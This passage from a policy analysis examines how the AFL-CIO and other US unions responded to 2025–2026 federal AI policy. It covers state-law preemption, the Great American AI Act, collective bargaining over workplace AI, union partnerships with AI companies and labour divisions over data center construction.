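The order did not itself overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365*. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, said that a president has no authority to preempt state laws by executive order. The administration would need Congress to pass a statute or a court to find that a state law violates the Constitution or existing federal law. State laws therefore continued to apply to employers, though Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* described how the federal government would discourage and challenge them.

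The Communications Workers of America, an AFL-CIO union, called the order "a shameful attack on working families" and accused Trump of holding rural communities' broadband money hostage. The AFL-CIO later signed a letter saying that the order infringed states' rights "while offering no federal alternative".

The administration published an outline of such an alternative on March 20, 2026. In it, the administration asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. Like the order and the plan, this framework did not change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). It did include a federal right against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, which would especially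 help actors and musicians. Workplace safety and discrimination matter in far more jobs, but the framework left them out, according to Bloomberg Government.

Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute criticized the push for preemption at a panel discussion on April 29. She argued that limiting state and local authority would leave workers exposed to risks that were already appearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026).

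The institute also helped lead a letter to Congress that spring from 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO and several large unions. The letter, in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), accused the administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs". Its most important policy request, that federal legislation be "a floor, not a ceiling", was more moderate. The signatories acknowledged that some states were doing nothing, and asked Congress for basic protections that would apply everywhere and states could exceed.

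This position is fuller than the defense of state laws in 2025, and it is partly compatible with the administration's. A national minimum would protect workers in states with no AI laws and might make some state laws unnecessary. But it would not give companies a single set of rules, since California or Illinois could still require more. The two sides could agree on a federal law and still disagree about whether it should stop states from passing stricter ones.

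That disagreement soon came up over a bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on June 4, 2026, for comment before introducing it. They said in Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that they wanted to protect Americans from emerging risks while keeping the country in the lead. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This ban would be much shorter than the original ten-year moratorium and probably narrower. A law like Illinois's, which governs employers' use of AI, might well survive a ban limited to development. Colorado's 2024 law would have been more exposed because it also put duties on developers.

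The AFL-CIO opposed the draft Great American AI Act. The presidents of two affiliated unions, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, said they were echoing the federation in giving it a "hard no". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies". This wording resembles the federation's attack on the Action Plan, although the draft offered more in return than the plan did.

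A coalition letter of June 18, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), acknowledged that the draft would strengthen federal standards, fund workforce training and require transparency from the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass all of these without preemption. Congress could in principle, but preemption may be what persuades Republicans and companies to accept the other measures. Industry was also divided over the supposed giveaway. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry groups as well as from labor and civil society.

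By September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the Senate's own bill. According to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so it was unclear which ones.

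The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The AFL-CIO has no known statement on the Senate draft, but it would have reason to object if the override covered state laws like Illinois's. Workers would then lose their right to know when an employer uses AI to judge them, in exchange for rules aimed at biological and nuclear threats.

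## Workers' voice and the differing responses of other unions

The AFL-CIO wants workers to have a say in AI when the government writes policy, when employers introduce systems, and when researchers and companies design them. The administration took public comments before it wrote the Action Plan, but the plan gives workers no role in later decisions about AI, either at work or in the laboratory.

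### Who had a say in the plan

The White House science office and the National Science Foundation invited comments from February 6 to March 15, 2025. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official archive of the responses, they invited universities, industry groups, companies, governments and "any other interested parties". The last category includes unions, which the invitation did not name.

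The musicians' union, the stagehands' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed a joint comment with the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees and several music-industry groups, including the record companies' association, RIAA (2025). They wanted AI developers to license copyrighted works before training models on them, and to get permission before using anyone's voice or likeness in training. The plan includes neither requirement. At its launch, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from.

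So the federation can't say the government never asked for input. But this comment was about the ownership of creative work, not surveillance or dismissal, and both unions and business groups signed it.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns. This supports the federation's view of whose concerns counted, but it doesn't prove that companies' letters shaped the plan, because the administration already agreed with much of what they wanted.

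The plan also calls for businesses and the public to comment on rules that hold AI back, and for the Labor Department to bring employers, industry groups and others together to define the skills that infrastructure jobs require. Unions can take part in such efforts but are not guaranteed a place. The AI Workforce Hub, for example, had no unions among its founding partners.

In 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, led a letter asking the administration to build the AFL-CIO's principles into its AI policies and purchasing, according to Gila Herald's *Bipartisan lawmakers urge the Trump Administration to adopt AFL-CIO’s worker-centered AI principles*.

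### The Workers First Initiative

Those principles come from the Workers First Initiative of October 2025, the federation's alternative to the administration's approach. It has eight priorities:

1. Stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining
2. Limits on harmful uses of AI at work
3. Copyright and intellectual property protection
4. Worker-centered training
5. A voice for workers in research and development
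6. Transparency and accountability
7. Good practice in government purchasing
8. Protection of civil rights and democracy

Several of the AFL-CIO's demands are worker protections rather than ways of giving workers a voice. It wants a human to review automated decisions, and workers to be able to appeal decisions about their schedules, discipline, pay, hiring or firing. It also wants workers to have the right to override an AI system on professional grounds without being punished, which would matter most to people such as nurses and pilots.

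The AFL-CIO's main disagreement with the Action Plan on training is over who should be in charge. The plan gives employers the lead, while the federation wants programs that unions run, alone or jointly with employers, including registered apprenticeships. It says unions' training centers together form the country's largest training institution after the Defense Department. The centers have considerable experience, but unions would also gain money and influence if the government adopted the federation's proposal.

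### Bargaining over AI at work

Federal law already requires private employers with unionized workers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. Employers and unions often disagree about whether this duty covers the decision to introduce a new technology. Employers have a clearer duty to bargain over its effects, such as layoffs. Adam Forman, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that a company must still notify the union and discuss the effects even if their contract reserves decisions about AI to management.

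The Action Plan addresses none of this. The federation wants employers to negotiate over the adoption of AI itself. In the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), delegates to its June convention demanded bargaining over both "development and deployment" in the private and public sectors.

Congress would probably have to act before private employers could be required to bargain over AI. Wu (2025), in *Trump's AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not A Seat at the Table*, pointed out that courts have generally read federal labor law as overriding state rules on bargaining. This is a problem for the AFL-CIO, which is concentrating on the states. California can require a warehouse to explain its quotas, but it probably can't require the company to bargain over the software that sets them. Wu mentioned a Harvard labor center's proposal to make the decision to deploy AI a mandatory subject of bargaining.

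Unions can still win a say through their contracts. In April 2026, Shuler gave the example of the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas, whose contracts require casinos to notify workers before introducing new technology. If a casino plans to install automated bartending, for example, the union has time to ask which jobs will change and to negotiate over training or severance. Notice alone does not let the union stop the project. That same month, Shuler described Las Vegas bartenders losing their jobs to AI systems that couldn't tell when a guest had drunk too much, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

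Other unions have won different terms. Hollywood studios must get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to copy them. Nurses have persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over software that calculates how much care patients need, but *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reported that nurses haven't been able to stop hospitals from using the software altogether.

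SAG-AFTRA's executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective" way to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He may be right about workers who have a strong union, but only about 10% of American workers belong to any union, as Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT pointed out. The non-union warehouse worker described earlier would gain nothing from the Culinary Union's clause unless a legislature passed a similar law or she and her coworkers formed a union.

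### Research and public purchasing

The plan recommends extensive federal support for AI research but gives workers no part in choosing or designing the projects. The AFL-CIO wants workers and unions to be involved whenever taxpayers fund AI research. It argues that workers know what a job requires better than a distant engineer, so their advice would prevent expensive mistakes. Nurses complain that staffing software misses things an experienced nurse would notice, and earlier advice from them might have prevented this.

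The federation has also sought a voice for workers without legislation. In December 2023 it agreed with Microsoft that workers and labor leaders would give the company's developers feedback on AI. Such an agreement is quicker than a new law, but it depends on the company's goodwill.

The government can act more directly when it buys AI for itself. The federation wants agencies to negotiate with their employees' unions before adopting tools that affect jobs or services. The plan instead tells agencies to give AI tools, with training, to all employees whose work could benefit. Four months before the plan came out, Trump signed an order ending collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national-security grounds. Employees there may get training in the tools but have no union contract through which to negotiate how they are used.

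AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the public employees' union's August convention, complained that state and local officials facing budget shortfalls were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

### The state task force

The federation wants its state task force to help unions bargain over AI and to draft model bills for state legislators, based on proposals in states such as California and Massachusetts. The task force's co-chair, Lorena Gonzalez, compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many unions blame for the loss of factory jobs.

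One of the bills she supported would have stopped California employers from relying primarily on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and banned tools that predict workers' behavior, emotions or personality. The state senate passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it that October. In June 2026 the other co-chair, Chrissy Lynch, criticized Newsom's executive order on AI as "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Unions have a similar complaint about the Action Plan's emphasis on studying AI's effects, so they disagree with Democrats such as Newsom as well as with Republicans.

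### Would workers' voice slow AI down?

Robert Atkinson, the think-tank president who called the federation's campaign "Luddite-inspired", said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, such as those that replaced elevator operators and gas station attendants. He argued that limiting AI's productivity gains would therefore mean "slower wage and economic growth".

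Shuler replies that unions are not against technology. She said at the National Press Club that many members are excited to use AI, and that unions are "anti-greed" and oppose companies that introduce it without workers' input. She also told Fortune (2026) why business leaders should work with unions on AI.

The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A casino that has to announce a new system in advance loses some time, but it may get a better system if workers point out problems. A Massachusetts bill that the Teamsters support would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The union argues that this protects the public as well as jobs. But it would remove most of the savings from driverless cars, so Atkinson's objection is much stronger against this bill.

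The AFL-CIO, which does not include the Teamsters, also wants to protect existing jobs. Its 2026 resolution called for using bargaining, legislation and other tools "to prevent job loss and degradation". If unions succeed, some useful changes will probably take longer. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on what would happen to workers if they lost their jobs, and the evidence that retraining alone would help them is weak.

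### Other unions in July 2025

Several unions joined a campaign against the White House's approach before the plan was released. The People's AI Action Plan, from the AI Now Institute and its allies, was a joint statement of aims rather than a detailed program. Its list of members includes AFT, the Service Employees International Union, the American Association of University Professors and the Writers Guild of America East.

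The AFL-CIO is not part of the coalition, though some of its affiliates are. National Nurses United is also absent, although its president, Cathy Kennedy, contributed a statement opposing the use of patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI. The AFL-CIO's absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since both groups want workers to help decide whether to use a technology at all. The federation may have preferred to publish its own principles, or been wary of joining environmental groups that oppose data centers.

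On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), appealed to Trump to save construction projects that the government or companies had canceled. In NABTU's *Blue-Collar Construction Workers and Their Families Need Your Help, Mr. President* (2025), he said that $17 billion in canceled energy projects had cost about 19,000 jobs that year. He also complained about lower wage standards for construction workers at Cape Canaveral. He did not mention the Action Plan.

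The same month, Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), wrote that AI and the energy transition were "a historic opportunity" for his union to grow, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). Meanwhile, a Teamsters leader in Massachusetts accused Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, of trying to make trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) had written in 2023 that it would not accept AI's effects as inevitable.

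These unions were reacting to how AI affected their own members. An electrician may spend several years building and upgrading data centers, while a call-center worker or driver gets none of that work and could lose a job to the software the centers run. Actors want protection from AI copies of themselves. Fox News reported that SAG-AFTRA praised the administration's March 2026 framework, which included a right against such copies, though other unions criticized it.

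### Partnerships with AI companies

In the summer of 2025, AFT also made a deal with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to put a combined $23 million over five years into free AI training for teachers, including a training center in New York. The deal gives the companies a way to reach teachers, who influence how schools use AI. It does not seem to have made the union much friendlier to the industry in Washington, since Weingarten later opposed the Great American AI Act.

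The building trades' partnerships are mainly about jobs. NABTU has worked with Microsoft and OpenAI on construction and training. In April 2026 it announced a labor agreement for a Michigan campus that is part of Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI and its partners.

CWA, by contrast, has negotiated contracts with Microsoft and news organizations that limit the use of AI at work. These contracts come closer than the other unions' arrangements to what the AFL-CIO means by worker voice. Training teachers or hiring union electricians is valuable, but it gives workers little control over how an employer uses AI on them.

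### The dispute over data centers

In 2026 these differences turned into an open dispute over whether to stop building data centers. In April Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause construction until it had passed AI safeguards for workers, and about half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with him. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. The nurses endorsed Sanders's bill, but the flight attendants did not formally endorse it. AFT said it did not support a moratorium.

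The IBEW responded in May by urging its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against any ban and for strong labor standards on the projects. It had good reason to worry about a ban. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that private spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Union officials told Construction Owners that data centers provided 40% to 50% of their members' hours in some areas.

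Critics such as Wu argue that data centers employ few people once built. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the IBEW, disputes that the work is temporary, saying that his union has contracts for years to come and that the equipment will need regular upgrades. Both could be right, because steady work for traveling electricians need not mean many permanent jobs for nearby towns.

The AFL-CIO tried to settle the matter at its Minneapolis convention in June. Delegates demanded that companies build and run data centers with union labor, pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and deal openly with unions and communities. They did not call for a moratorium. Shuler answered "No" when Mueller suggested to her that she would not support one.

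This compromise mostly suits the building trades, who keep their work and may get better terms. It also helps communities worried about their electricity bills. It does much less for a flight attendant or an office worker who fears the technology itself, since a data center built by union members can run the same software as any other. The resolution addresses that fear by also demanding bargaining and limits on AI at work, but the federation did not call for construction to wait until those demands are met. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, said the resolution fell short.

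The argument continued after the convention. In an August article in The New York Times, Slaiman urged the public to support data centers. In September, Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, replied in The Guardian that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible.

In November voters supported most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centers. Mills Rodrigo argued that the labor movement can't benefit from this opposition unless its unions agree or it overrules some of the most powerful ones. But to overrule them, the AFL-CIO would have to ask electricians and plumbers to give up work they have now to protect other members from job losses that may come later.
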